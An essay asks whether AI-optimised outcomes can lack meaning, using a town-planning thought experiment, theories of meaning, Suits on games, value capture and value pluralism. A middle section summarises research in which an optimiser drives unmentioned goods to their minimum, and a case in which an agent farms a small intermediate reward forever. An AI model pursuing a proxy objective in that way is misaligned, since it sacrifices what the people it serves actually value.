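# Optimised and meaningful futures: can efficiency and purpose come apart in a world run by AI?

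## The question and the terms it needs

Most ethical writing about artificial intelligence concerns harms such as biased decisions, invaded privacy and injuries caused by machines. In a smaller body of work, writers instead suppose that AI systems run most of the economy and much of public life, do what people ask, and get better results than people would have. They ask whether such a world would secure everything people value or lack something that good results cannot replace. They usually describe what might be missing as purpose or meaning, and they draw on older work in ethics about what makes a life meaningful.

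Suppose a town votes to hand its planning to an AI system. The residents choose the targets: affordable rents, clean air, a school place for every child, a park within a short walk of every home, and buses that come on time. The system decides where to put houses, which streets to close to cars and what to build on the site of the old dairy. After ten years it has met every target, but some residents say the town is no longer theirs. They accept the figures and like the improved bus service. Their complaint is that they used to shape the town themselves, if rather badly, and now they only live in it. Have they lost anything of value, or do they just miss what they were used to?

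The same worry applies to a single person's day. Nyholm and Rüther (2023), in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, describe someone whose fridge and phone determine what they eat for breakfast. A self-driving car suggests a stop at the gym because its seat has detected a little extra weight. A language model drafts affectionate messages to the person's partner, and the couple meet only when a recommender system predicts that both will be in the right mood. Nothing goes wrong in this day, but Nyholm and Rüther ask whether a life made up of such days would deserve pride or admiration.

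### Outcomes, ends and authors

An outcome is the state of the world that results from a choice. Philosophers dispute whether a description of that state should include how it came about. On the narrow reading, the town's outcome consists of the houses, the buses, the air and the condition of the residents, while the wide reading also includes the fact that a machine drew up the plans. The economist Amartya Sen prefers the wide reading. Qizilbash argues in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach* that whether Sen's approach to ethics counts as consequentialist (roughly, as judging choices by their consequences) depends on which definition of consequentialism one adopts. In this report, "outcome" has the narrow meaning unless qualified.

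Optimisation is choosing the option that scores highest on a stated measure. Efficiency is achieving more of a given end with the same means, or the same amount with less. Someone has to supply the end first. *Equity, social justice and the 'efficient economy'* points out that nobody can know the most efficient use of resources before knowing what they are meant to achieve. In the town, the residents supplied the ends by asking for affordable rents and punctual buses, and the system is efficient at providing them.

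A purpose is an end that gives someone a reason to act. Authorship is bringing something about through one's own choices and efforts, alone or with others, and it comes in degrees. The residents voted for the handover and chose the targets, so they are authors of their town in roughly the way that a client is an author of the house an architect designs for her. The dissenters think they used to be authors in a fuller sense. Gervet's *Does meaning require authorship?* asks whether humanity as a whole could remain an author of history or would become "only its audience". Gervet says that a scientist wants to make the discovery and would not be content to read about it. That is plausible about many scientists, but it leaves open whether a scientist who only reads about the discovery has lost something important or is just disappointed.

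### Meaning in life

Meaning in life is one way a life can be worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) reports wide agreement among analytic philosophers that meaning is good for its own sake, that a life can have more or less of it, and that it differs from both happiness and moral rightness. The standard illustration of how it differs from happiness is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that feeds its user pleasant experiences. A life inside it could be very happy, but few people would call it meaningful. Someone who becomes an excellent dancer may also add meaning to her life without becoming a morally better person.

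Philosophers disagree much more about what gives a life meaning. On subjective theories, a life has meaning if the person cares in some suitable way about what she does. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods, after condemning Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill for ever, took pity on him and injected him with a substance that made him love rolling stones above everything else. Taylor thought this would turn a dreadful existence into a good one.

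The survey chapter *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in life* defines objective theories as those on which an activity or relationship can make someone's life more meaningful even if she is entirely indifferent to it. A charity worker who relieves a great deal of suffering but finds the work boring would still have a meaningful life to some degree.

Hybrid theories hold that a meaningful life requires both caring about something and that thing being worth caring about. Susan Wolf gives the best-known version in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), which holds that meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. A woman whose world revolves around her goldfish has the love but not a sufficiently worthy object. An assembly-line worker who takes no pride in useful work is doing something worthwhile but doesn't care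 about it.

Wolf reaches this view by considering two versions of Taylor's example. In the first, the injection stops Sisyphus from finding his task boring, but the task is as futile as before, and many people will feel that his life still lacks something. Since he feels as fulfilled as anyone could, the missing thing cannot be a feeling. Wolf even doubts that the injection has done him a favour, because she can imagine it working only by deluding him about what stone-rolling has to offer or by dulling his mind until he cannot notice how little that is. In the second version, the rolling stone, unbeknownst to Sisyphus, frightens off vultures that would otherwise bring terror and disease to a nearby community. If he does not care about this benefit, Wolf finds it hard to see how it makes his life any more meaningful.

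A subjectivist can resist the first half of this argument by accepting that the contented Sisyphus lives well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some do accept such conclusions, often because they doubt that anyone can justify claims about objective value. Objectivists have not agreed on what makes a project objectively worthwhile. So it would be rash to base a verdict about the town on any one of these theories.

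These theories still show where the disagreement lies. For a subjectivist, the dissenters have lost a source of meaning if they cared about running the town, while a neighbour who never wanted to attend a planning meeting has lost nothing. An objectivist has to decide whether making a town together is worthwhile in itself or only as a way of getting a good town. Most objective theories tie meaning to exercising agency, which gives the dissenters' view a little support, although some recent writers hold that being loved or resting can also give a life meaning.

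Wolf's condition requires a person to actively create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise affirm a valuable thing, not just appreciate it passively. This is less demanding than it first appears, because residents who no longer plan their town can still protect and honour it, for example by sweeping the steps and holding a festival. Her theory explains why it might matter that the residents have something to do, but it doesn't establish that this must be planning.

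Another difficulty is that "theirs" is plural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a people or an organisation can have meaning beyond the sum of its members' shares is under-explored, so the dissenters may be talking about something philosophers have hardly begun to analyse.

### The post-instrumental condition

The residents of the town have given up one activity, but they still have jobs and still bring up children. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world where AI far more capable than any human has made labour obsolete and no practical purpose requires any human effort. He calls this the post-instrumental condition.

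The post-instrumental condition goes further than the end of scarcity or employment. People without jobs would still have practical reasons to exercise or study, but in this condition those reasons disappear too. Hammerton (2024), in a review that shares the title of Bostrom's book, *Deep Utopia*, picks out two of its examples: tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, and brain editing that installs knowledge without study. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the wider loss of practical reasons "deep redundancy". Even parenting might become redundant. The Independent quotes his suggestion that a machine could become so good a substitute that parents who insisted on raising their children themselves would slightly harm them. A child's drawing for its parents is one of the few exceptions to this redundancy.

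People can still have unmet wants under this condition. Two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world cannot both have it, as Bostrom remarks in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). But wanting more would no longer be a reason to work, because machines would do any useful work better and more cheaply.

In the same interview, Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton. Needs such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth hold a human life in shape from outside, and he wonders what would do so once those needs were gone. He also uses a narrower notion of purpose than the one defined above: a worthwhile aim that takes effort over time and draws on a person's capacities. Someone with such an aim, like getting fit or redecorating her home, could ask a machine for the result and have it at once, and it is not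 obvious why she should then do the work herself. Bostrom is still optimistic about life in this condition, partly because people could adopt goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do.

All of this is far more speculative than the case of the town. The dissenters could be right about their loss even if a post-instrumental world never arrives, because their complaint depends only on a machine having taken over one valued activity.

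### Three complaints the residents might have

"The town is no longer ours" could express quite different objections, and they call for different replies.

It could be a complaint about the measure. Perhaps the old dairy had an archway where people sheltered from the rain and got talking. Nobody thought to set a target for that, and the system put flats there. The targets were proxies, measurable quantities that stood in for what the residents cared about, and they left out part of it.

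It could instead be a complaint about the ranking. The town can have more homes or more quiet, and even if everyone can measure both, the system still has to decide how much quiet a home is worth. Some residents may object that no correct rate of exchange exists, which is roughly what philosophers mean when they call two values incommensurable. Health economists face both difficulties. The services that produce the largest total gain in health may not go to the people in the worst health. *Making the trade-off between efficiency and equity* lists what planners need before they can trade total health against fairness, including the ability to measure fairness and an agreed basis for how much it should count. Planners could easily have the first without the second.

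The remaining possibility is a complaint about authorship. The results are right in every detail, but the residents did not bring them about.

Now suppose that every feature of the town that anybody values, including the archway, is measured perfectly. Suppose also that the residents agree on a ranking of all the states the town could be in, and that the system delivers the top one. (A value pluralist, who holds that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one, may doubt that such a ranking could be correct, but we can assume for now that it is.) These assumptions remove the complaints about the measure and the ranking, but not the complaint about authorship.

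Let *s* be the state of the town and *h* the history that led to it. The measure and the ranking together assign a score *u*(*s*) to each state. If the residents had planned the town themselves and reached the same physical and social arrangements, with the same feelings about them, *h* would be different but *s* would be the same, and so would *u*(*s*). The dissenters claim that some value depends on *h*. If they are right, no improvement in *u* will reflect that value, because *u* takes only *s* as its input.

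An obvious reply is to score the pair (*s*, *h*) instead, which means adopting the wide reading of "outcome". The ranking can then include authorship, and the best option for the system might be to hand some of the planning back. It would take a longer argument to decide whether this answers the dissenters or concedes their point.

Feelings are also part of *s*. If the dissenters are only sad, a perfect measure will register their sadness and the system can respond, for instance by consulting them on the colour of the benches until they feel involved. Their complaint is about more than sadness only if something would still be missing then. On what Wolf calls the Fulfillment View, nothing would be missing, because only feelings of fulfilment count. Anyone who thinks that the contented Sisyphus lacks something can accept that the dissenters could be right. But the dissenters still have to show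 that a town's history is the kind of thing that matters, which the notation cannot establish.

### Neighbouring questions

Two other worries about AI are easily confused with this one. The more familiar is that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was about what happens if AI development goes wrong. His later book, *Deep Utopia*, assumes that people have developed the technology safely and use it well, and Hammerton describes the move between the two as a shift from an existential threat to an "existentialist" one. The town example likewise assumes that the system has no hidden aims and that the residents can end the arrangement at any election.

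The other worry is about who gets the benefits. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that what Bostrom calls shallow utopias are concerned with distributing scarce goods fairly, and a town could in principle make this one of its targets. We can therefore also assume that every neighbourhood has its fair share. Both worries may well be more urgent than any of the dissenters' complaints. Hammerton expects many readers to regard meaning in a post-instrumental world as a low priority at present.

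The handover could also give people at least as much meaning as it takes away. Nyholm and Rüther coin the term "meaningfulness gap" for what happens when AI takes over tasks that people found meaningful and nothing equally meaningful replaces them. They also describe the opposite case, in which AI takes over tasks that people found meaningless and frees their time for better ones. Some residents of the town presumably hated planning meetings and now have time for activities they value more.

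### What could count as evidence

Argument can show that good results could occur without meaning. The case of the contented Sisyphus is useful because Wolf can assume that Sisyphus's feelings are as good as possible and then ask whether anything still seems to be missing. Bostrom defends his extreme case similarly, as a "philosophical particle accelerator" for studying the elementary constituents of our values. But a thought experiment cannot measure how large a loss is. Hammerton makes this objection to Bostrom, who suggests that the pleasures of utopia might make up for a shortage of meaning but does not defend an account of how to weigh the two. Intuitions about such cases also vary, and Wolf concedes that people will disagree about the goldfish.

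We have to look at experiments and observed cases to learn what people value and how they fare without it. Researchers can test whether people will accept a worse result to choose for themselves, or follow what happens to people who lose their work. Such findings are direct evidence of whether the dissenters are unusual, but they cannot show that the dissenters are right to care, since people can value things that are not worth much. Also, people who are out of work today live among others who have jobs, which may be a large part of why being out of work is hard.

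Surveys record what people say they want, and that evidence is weakest when the question concerns a world no respondent has lived in. Bostrom observes in the Clearer Thinking interview that people's goals and sense of themselves depend on where they stand now, so imagining a radically different life can feel like contemplating somebody else's. A poll of the town before the handover would have this problem. A poll ten years later would be more informative, at least among residents old enough to remember the planning meetings.

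## Whether efficiency can supply a purpose

Suppose some residents of the town now have free time and wonder what to do with it. The AI system can work out how to learn Portuguese in the fewest hours, or how to see the most friends in a weekend, but efficiency alone gives nobody a reason to do either.

This remark rests on two claims. The first is that efficiency presupposes an end, so it cannot determine which end to pursue. A plan to fill a valley with houses and a plan to keep it empty can be equally efficient, so the efficiency of either plan is no reason to want its result. The second is that some ends include the way they are reached. People tend to describe an end by its last moment, such as standing on a summit or holding a finished scarf, when they also want to get there in a particular way. A quicker method then achieves a different end, even though the last moment looks the same.

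Efficiency can give people new ends, but these usually matter only because they serve an earlier goal. Someone who wants to be a doctor discovers that she has to pass chemistry, and passing chemistry becomes an end. If she gives up on medicine, the chemistry loses its point, unless she has grown fond of it. Aristotle argues near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never stop and their desires would be empty.

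An engineer might also love efficiency and happily spend her evenings taking minutes off a bus timetable. She has a purpose, but what she values is solving a problem well, and an efficient timetable does not give her neighbours a reason to share her hobby.

An AI system could still help someone choose an end, for example by pointing out that learning Portuguese would let a resident talk to her grandmother. That is reasoning about what is worth doing, and the argument gives no reason to think that only people can do it. Its conclusion is about efficiency, and it applies whether a person or a machine does the calculating.

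### Making, doing and calculating

Aristotle distinguishes making, which aims at a product separate from the activity, from doing, in which acting well is itself the end. Building is a kind of making, and its product is a house. If a machine builds a house as good as the builder's, it has achieved everything that building was for, considered purely as making. Someone who stands by a friend in trouble may also hope to achieve something by it, but standing by the friend is already part of what she is after, so it makes much less sense to ask a machine to do it for her.

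The same activity can fall on either side of the distinction. A carpenter may want the table, the carpentry or both, and only one who wants just the table should be indifferent to how it is made. Katie Leonard, a school teacher, gives a modern example in the opinion piece *Efficiency Isn't the Point* (2026): the novelist Kurt Vonnegut once advised some pupils to write a six-line poem as well as they could, show it to no one, and tear it up. A machine that wrote the poem faster would not help them, because the purpose of the exercise is to write it themselves.

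Leonard also describes a researcher who spends weeks on a literature review that AI could do instead. She fears that the researcher would then miss chance discoveries and know the subject less well. Both would be real losses, but they are losses in results, and a better tool might prevent them by flagging the odd footnote or teaching the researcher what they missed. The torn-up poem supports Leonard's thesis better, because it leaves no result for a tool to improve.

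The sociologist Max Weber drew a related distinction in *Economy and Society* (1922). In instrumentally rational action, people use their expectations about things and other people to pursue ends they have calculated. In value-rational action, they do something because they believe it has value for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. A man who keeps a promise to a dead friend at great expense acts rationally in this second sense, although he looks foolish from the instrumental standpoint. Weber's distinction differs slightly from Aristotle's, because a person can act from duty without taking any satisfaction in the activity.

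Weber's instrumental rationality is also broader than efficiency. It includes weighing ends against each other, which he says a person may do by taking her wants as given and ranking them by urgency. An AI system could do the same for a town, but the ends would still come from the residents' wants.

The philosopher Max Horkheimer thought that modern people had come to regard calculating the means to given ends as the whole of reason. In *The End of Reason*, he summarises the features of reason in business and in modern war as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends". Later, in *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) used "subjective reason" for the faculty that classifies, infers and deduces in the service of purposes people more or less take for granted, with little attention to whether those purposes are reasonable. He contrasted it with an older idea of objective reason, which was supposed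 to be able to judge the purposes too.

Horkheimer's claim that reason has shrunk is very sweeping as history, and it would not persuade a follower of David Hume. On a Humean view, desires have always set people's ends and reason has always served them, so reason has not shrunk. Horkheimer and the Humean disagree about whether reason can judge ends, but they can agree that showing a means to be efficient is not a way of judging the end it serves. The argument about where ends come from depends only on that point of agreement.

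### The climber and the helicopter

The claim that some ends contain their means needs more support, and games are the clearest place to look for it. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, defines playing a game by four elements. The player aims at a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball being in a cup. She uses only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. And she accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible. He summarises playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

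The last element is mainly what distinguishes games from other activities, since people reject efficient means outside games as well, usually because of side effects. Suits gives the example of cutting off one's head to cure a toothache. Runners, however, stay off the infield because cutting across it would mean they were no longer racing, not because it is dangerous.

He makes the point with a dialogue. Smith wants to get from A to C, where there is a good concert, and learns that a rule forbids him to take the fastest route, through B. He asks another traveller, Jones, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he has no particular interest in being at C. His goal is "to get from A to C without going through B", and to do so before a rival does. Repealing the rule would make the trip easier for Smith but leave Jones with nothing to do.

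A photographer at the foot of a cliff who wants the view from the top will accept a helicopter ride, and so will a doctor whose patient is lying injured up there. Both are in Smith's position. A climber will normally decline, and Suits's definition explains why this isn't stupid. The helicopter would get her to the top, where she is trying to go, but only by means that climbing excludes, so it can't give her a successful climb.

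In a later book, *The Grasshopper*, Suits considers the objection that a mountaineer needs no special rules because the mountain is difficult enough. He imagines Edmund Hillary struggling to the top of Everest and meeting a stranger who came up the other side by escalator. To go on climbing, Hillary must now either refuse to use escalators or find a mountain without one. In a world run by AI, a new machine can likewise make a necessary obstacle unnecessary, and people who carry on as before are then accepting an obstacle they could avoid. The residents who once planned their own town did it because nobody else would. If they carried on after the system could do it better, they would be closer to Jones than they used to be.

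Suits leaves open why anyone would want to be like Jones. He suggests that games let people exercise capacities for which ordinary life has little use, and he later described utopia as a life of playing games. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen pays closer attention to the player's motives. In *Games and the art of agency*, he argues that people can temporarily take on ends for the experience of pursuing them. He calls this striving play, and contrasts it with achievement play, in which the player mainly wants to win. *Games*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of his later book, describes striving play as reversing the usual relation of means and ends, because the struggle is the end and trying to win is a means of becoming absorbed in it.

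An easier opponent separates these two kinds of player, because someone who only wants to win should welcome one, while a striving player would rather have an even match. The helicopter does not separate them, since a ride to the top would not count as a win either. Nguyen, who climbs boulders, gives an example in *The Aesthetics of Rock Climbing*, an essay for the same magazine. He watched a stronger climber spend about three hours on one move and finally finish the route, screaming and with a bleeding finger. The man was glum because his style had been terrible. He rested for twenty minutes, climbed the route again, beautifully, and then climbed it once more. If he had only wanted to get to the top, the second ascent would have been pointless.

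We can't tell from one anecdote about an unusually keen climber how common such motives are, but mountaineers in general do seem to recognise them. In 1985 Voytek Kurtyka and Robert Schauer climbed the west face of Gasherbrum IV in the Karakoram, and a storm forced them down before they reached the summit. Many mountaineers count it among the great climbs of the century, even though the pair lost on a strict reading of Suits.

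Camp, one of Nguyen's critics, holds that such motives exist outside games too, since people move in and out of temporary aims throughout ordinary life. Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that games are distinctive in how they regulate which reasons carry over between play and the rest of life. It would be better for the town if Camp were right, because planning a street is not much like bouldering. People have to live on the street afterwards, and bad drains are a problem for them even if the planners found the work absorbing.

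The climber example shows that a more efficient method can fail to deliver what a person wants, but it takes a further argument to show that she is right to want it. As Suits points out, almost any state of affairs can be the goal of a game, so it is easy to construct ends that include the means of reaching them. The contented Sisyphus could make a game of rolling his stone by forbidding himself to use a lever. He would then have a purpose that no machine could fulfil for him, but Wolf would still ask whether it was worth having.

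### When the measure takes over

In the examples so far, the machine has either reached the wrong goal efficiently or reached the right one in the wrong way. A third problem begins with a sensible measure. Suppose a teacher has 100 hours with a class. She spends *x* hours on work that the exam measures and *y* hours on making the children curious, which nothing measures. Let the true value of her teaching be √(*xy*), so that an extra hour on either activity is worth more when she spends more time on the other.

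| Recorded hours (*x*) | Unrecorded hours (*y*) | True value √(*xy*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | about 49 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the teacher starts with only 10 recorded hours, neglecting the exam, a target for *x* helps her class a lot. The class loses only about one point if she goes past the even split to 60 recorded hours, but it loses thirty when she moves from 90 to 100, even though exam results keep improving throughout. A half-hearted optimiser might stop before doing harm, but a thorough one ends up with 100 hours of *x* and none of *y*, because every hour of *y* could have gone into *x*.

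Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from growing together. A robot receives an objective that mentions only some of these features, and it keeps changing the world until it approaches the best attainable score. If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned feature will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an unmentioned feature slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one and score higher, so the state would not be final.

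The teacher's 100 hours are an instance of this theorem. The theorem alone does not imply disaster, because the lowest possible level of a feature may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a stronger theorem, under which the person's utility can fall below any given level, but it needs two further conditions. The first is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some unmentioned feature can fall far enough. The teacher's example fails the second condition, since neither the hours of curiosity nor the value of her teaching can go below zero. Trust between neighbours might satisfy it better, because distrust can turn into feuding.

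How much is lost also depends on how the goods combine. Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best arrangement has 5 of each, which totals 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement will reach about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, which totals about 14. The loss is substantial, but the total is still well above the zero in the teacher example.

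To remedy this, the paper proposes that the robot hold the unmentioned features fixed, or that people keep watching what it does and change its objective as they go. Under further assumptions, including that the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an objective naming the features people currently care about most will bring improvement for a while, until people need to choose the features again. The model therefore relies on people, rather than the optimiser, to keep saying what matters.

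*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting an optimiser's power to reduce the danger from a bad objective, which is roughly the advice to stop the teacher at 60 hours. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that an objective can go badly wrong even if it leaves nothing out. In its main example, an agent earns a large reward for reaching its real goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the designer mistakenly attaches a twentieth of that reward to an intermediate state. The agent can collect the small reward at every step by staying there, and this earns more reward on average, so it never goes on to the goal. It is like a medical student who keeps sitting chemistry exams for ever because each pass brings a small prize. The theorem covers one stylised case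 and does not show how often designers make this mistake.

### Value capture

In all these models, the person's values stay fixed, so the teacher can still be dismayed that her students lack curiosity. Nguyen's term "value capture" describes people whose values have changed, so that such a result no longer dismays them.

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) gives three conditions for value capture: a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; their surroundings present them with an explicit and usually simplified expression of some value, often a number; and that expression, unmodified, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in that area. Nguyen opens with a couple on holiday in Europe who would not go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps on their Fitbits. He guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

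If someone uses a step count for a few months, asks whether she feels better, and drops it if she doesn't, she is using a proxy under the control of her fuller values, which is not value capture. But a person who buys a step counter precisely in order to be gripped by it can still be captured, because consent makes no difference. Captured people also don't have to change how they talk, so an academic may go on saying that he cares about truth and understanding while judging every article he writes by its citations.

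The best evidence that Nguyen cites is a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the rankings of American law schools. Before a magazine began to publish the rankings, schools pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards the rankings dominated most applicants' choices. This was partly prudent, since employers read the rankings too, and the schools may have changed course only to keep their donors and students. Espeland and Sauder report that most applicants seemed to care about the rankings directly, but they base this claim on online discussions, where such motives are hard to tell apart. Nguyen's other example avoids part of this difficulty, because governments became very invested in their place on the United Nations' Human Development Index although it carried no concrete reward.

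Value capture can give people a purpose, which makes it a hard case for the claim that efficiency cannot supply one. The couple with the Fitbits have a goal that gets them out of bed, but efficiency did not provide it. The device's makers chose to count steps, partly because steps are easy to count, and the couple adopted that choice without adapting it to their own lives. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that a technology, like an institution, can present people with the simplified value.

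Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, applies the idea to AI systems. She argues that a system pursuing a quantified value will find the easiest way to reach the number, which rarely preserves what the value was about. She calls the result value capture "at machine speed and civilizational scale". Her main analogy is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Germany, which she takes from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Foresters planted timber trees in straight lines and cleared the undergrowth. Yields rose, and the damage to the soil and the trees became visible only generations later. The paper is a conceptual review and does not measure whether AI has captured anyone's values. The forest is also a better example of an omitted good than of value capture, since the foresters could presumably see that dying trees were bad.

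### Was the end just badly specified?

An engineer may object that the earlier examples each show a mistake in the objective, which a better objective would fix. The exam left out curiosity, the Fitbit left out opera and the foresters left out the soil.

This is right for the proxy example. If the target is √(*xy*) itself, the optimiser does best with an even split, and harder optimisation only makes it more likely to reach that split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept the general point that better optimisation produces more value for a person if the objective completely represents what that person wants. Writing such an objective may be hopelessly difficult in practice, but that does not show that efficiency and value diverge in principle.

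Schmer-Galunder resists even this, arguing that precisely specified values still make poor targets. One of her reasons is that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas courage, for example, is a matter of the right amount. This is not convincing, because a thermostat is set to the right amount of heat, and an objective can peak in the middle, as √(*xy*) does over 100 hours. Her stronger example is friendship, which she says is no longer friendship if someone pursues it for its social utility. The problem there is the motive, which a more accurate measure of friendship would not fix.

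The objection does not refute the claim about where ends come from. Calling an end badly specified means comparing it with the end one should have specified, and somebody must already have a view about what that is. The engineer, for example, did not learn from efficiency that curiosity belonged in the formula.

The climber's case is more complicated. The engineer can say that "be at the summit" was a poor description of her goal, and Jones would agree. The goal Jones describes can be specified well, and the specification includes the route. But if the goal is that she climbs the cliff, the machine can't fulfil it by taking her place. It can only help, for example by forecasting the weather and checking the ropes. The engineer can therefore keep the principle that a complete objective is safe to optimise, but must admit that some complete objectives require the machine to leave part of the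 work to people. It is harder to say whether an optimiser can really take account of such goals by adding the process to the outcome.

Value capture causes a different problem for the engineer, who relies on people to improve the specification. In the model of the robot, people notice what has gone missing from the world and revise the objective, which works because their own values have not changed. People whose values had been captured would be pleased with the same world. If the town's residents have come to judge it by rents and punctual buses, they may never ask for the archway back. And if they were still working out what they wanted from the town when the targets were set, the engineer never had a complete list of their values to copy.

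## Value pluralism and the limits of a single ranking

The residents' complaint about the ranking would still apply even if an engineer had a complete list of their values. If there is no correct way to weigh some values against each other, an AI system could know everything about the town and its people and still be unable to work out which plan is best.

### Berlin against the final harmony

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) says that when people agree about ends, only questions about means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those. He thought that politics exists because people disagree about ends. Anyone who expects all political problems to become technical ones must therefore expect that disagreement to disappear.

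Berlin argues against monism, which he describes as the belief that all genuine values fit together in the end, so that a single formula could in principle reconcile them. Philosophers now usually define monism as the view that only one value, such as pleasure, is basic and that other things are good because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* says monism has the advantage of simplicity, since most of the hard work is over once monists have identified the basic value. Pluralists have to explain how their values relate to each other and how anyone can compare them.

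Berlin argues mainly from experience. People who want both liberty and equality, or both justice and mercy, keep finding that more of one means less of the other. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he goes further and calls the idea of a world containing every good thing incoherent, because complete liberty for wolves would mean death for lambs. Some choices therefore bring a loss that nothing repairs. Someone who gives up liberty for equality may be doing the right thing, but she has less liberty than before, and Berlin thinks it is a confusion to call the equality she gains another kind of liberty.

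Conflict alone does not refute monism, because a woman who cares only about pleasure may still have to choose between a concert and a dinner on the same evening. If she picks the more pleasant one, she loses some pleasure but gets more of it in return. A resident who gives up an old building for flats gets something different in return, and a monist has trouble explaining that kind of loss.

Berlin also claims that if all values could be ranked on one scale, a slide rule could in principle make our moral decisions, which would contradict our knowledge that people are free agents. This argument is weaker, because a shopper who knows which of two identical tins is cheaper is still free to buy the other, and a scale could exist even if nobody knew how to read it. Berlin himself ranks options that serve different values when he approves of compulsory schooling on the grounds that ignorance is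 worse for people than the restraint needed to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds many ambiguities in his account of pluralism and says they encouraged other philosophers to work on the subject.

### Many values, no scale, no ranking

Much of that later work separates three claims. The first, plurality, is that there are several basic values. The second is that no common scale measures them all. The third, incompleteness, is that some pairs of options have no ranking, because neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for both the lack of a scale and the lack of a ranking, and *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* describes the recent literature as "riddled with terminological confusion". In *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2021) distinguish the two by applying "incommensurable" to values, such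 as liberty and equality, and "incomparable" to options, such as training as a lawyer or as a philosopher.

Different basic values can still be measured on a common scale. Someone could believe that knowledge and pleasure are both basic and that an hour of understanding is worth two hours of fun. A ranking can also be complete without a common scale. A later version of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, describes what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. If homes trumped heritage, the town would always choose the plan with more homes and consider heritage only to break ties. It could then rank every plan, although no amount of heritage would be worth even one home.

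Whether a single formula can reproduce the trumping order depends on how the town scores the two goods. If it scores both in whole numbers from 0 to 100, the formula 101 × homes + heritage reproduces the order exactly, because one extra point for homes always outweighs a full 100 for heritage. If the scores can take any value from 0 to 100, the order still compares every pair of plans, but no formula that gives each plan one number can reproduce it, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s.

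Few people accept a view as strict as trumping. Griffin proposes a milder idea, discontinuity, in which enough of one value can outrank any further amount of another. Residents might think that once everyone has a decent home, keeping the last medieval street matters more than any number of spare bedrooms.

### Three plans for the old dairy

Suppose the system has three plans for the site of the old dairy and has not yet built there. It scores each plan from 0 to 100 on homes and on heritage, and everyone accepts the scores.

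| Plan | Homes | Heritage | Total, equal weights | Total, 0.6 on homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 66 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 65 | 62 |
| C | 45 | 60 | 52.5 | 51 |

B scores higher than C on both counts, so nobody who cares about homes and heritage has a reason to choose C. The system can work that out on its own. Neither A nor B scores higher than the other on both counts, and economists say such plans lie on the Pareto frontier. With equal weights, B scores 65 and A scores 60, but with a weight of 0.6 on homes and 0.4 on heritage, A scores 66 and B scores 62.

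The weights set a rate of exchange between homes and heritage. At 0.6 for homes and 0.4 for heritage, a point for homes is worth 1.5 points for heritage. A scores 40 more points than B for homes and 50 fewer for heritage, so the plans tie when a point for homes is worth 1.25 points for heritage, which is a homes weight of five ninths, or about 0.56. A wins if the weight is higher and B wins if it is lower, but nothing in the table shows which it should be. The optimiser has to get the weight from somewhere else, such as a vote, past decisions or an instruction from the council.

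It also needs to know that adding weighted scores is the right way to combine them. Suppose a fourth plan scored 62 on homes and 58 on heritage. A resident who wants neither good to do badly might like it best, because its lower score is 58, compared with 50 for B and 30 for A. Yet no weighting will select it, since A or B always has a higher total. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, raises both difficulties for ordinary purchases. A buyer who has somehow listed and scored two dozen criteria must still decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, and the criteria may not combine by simple addition.

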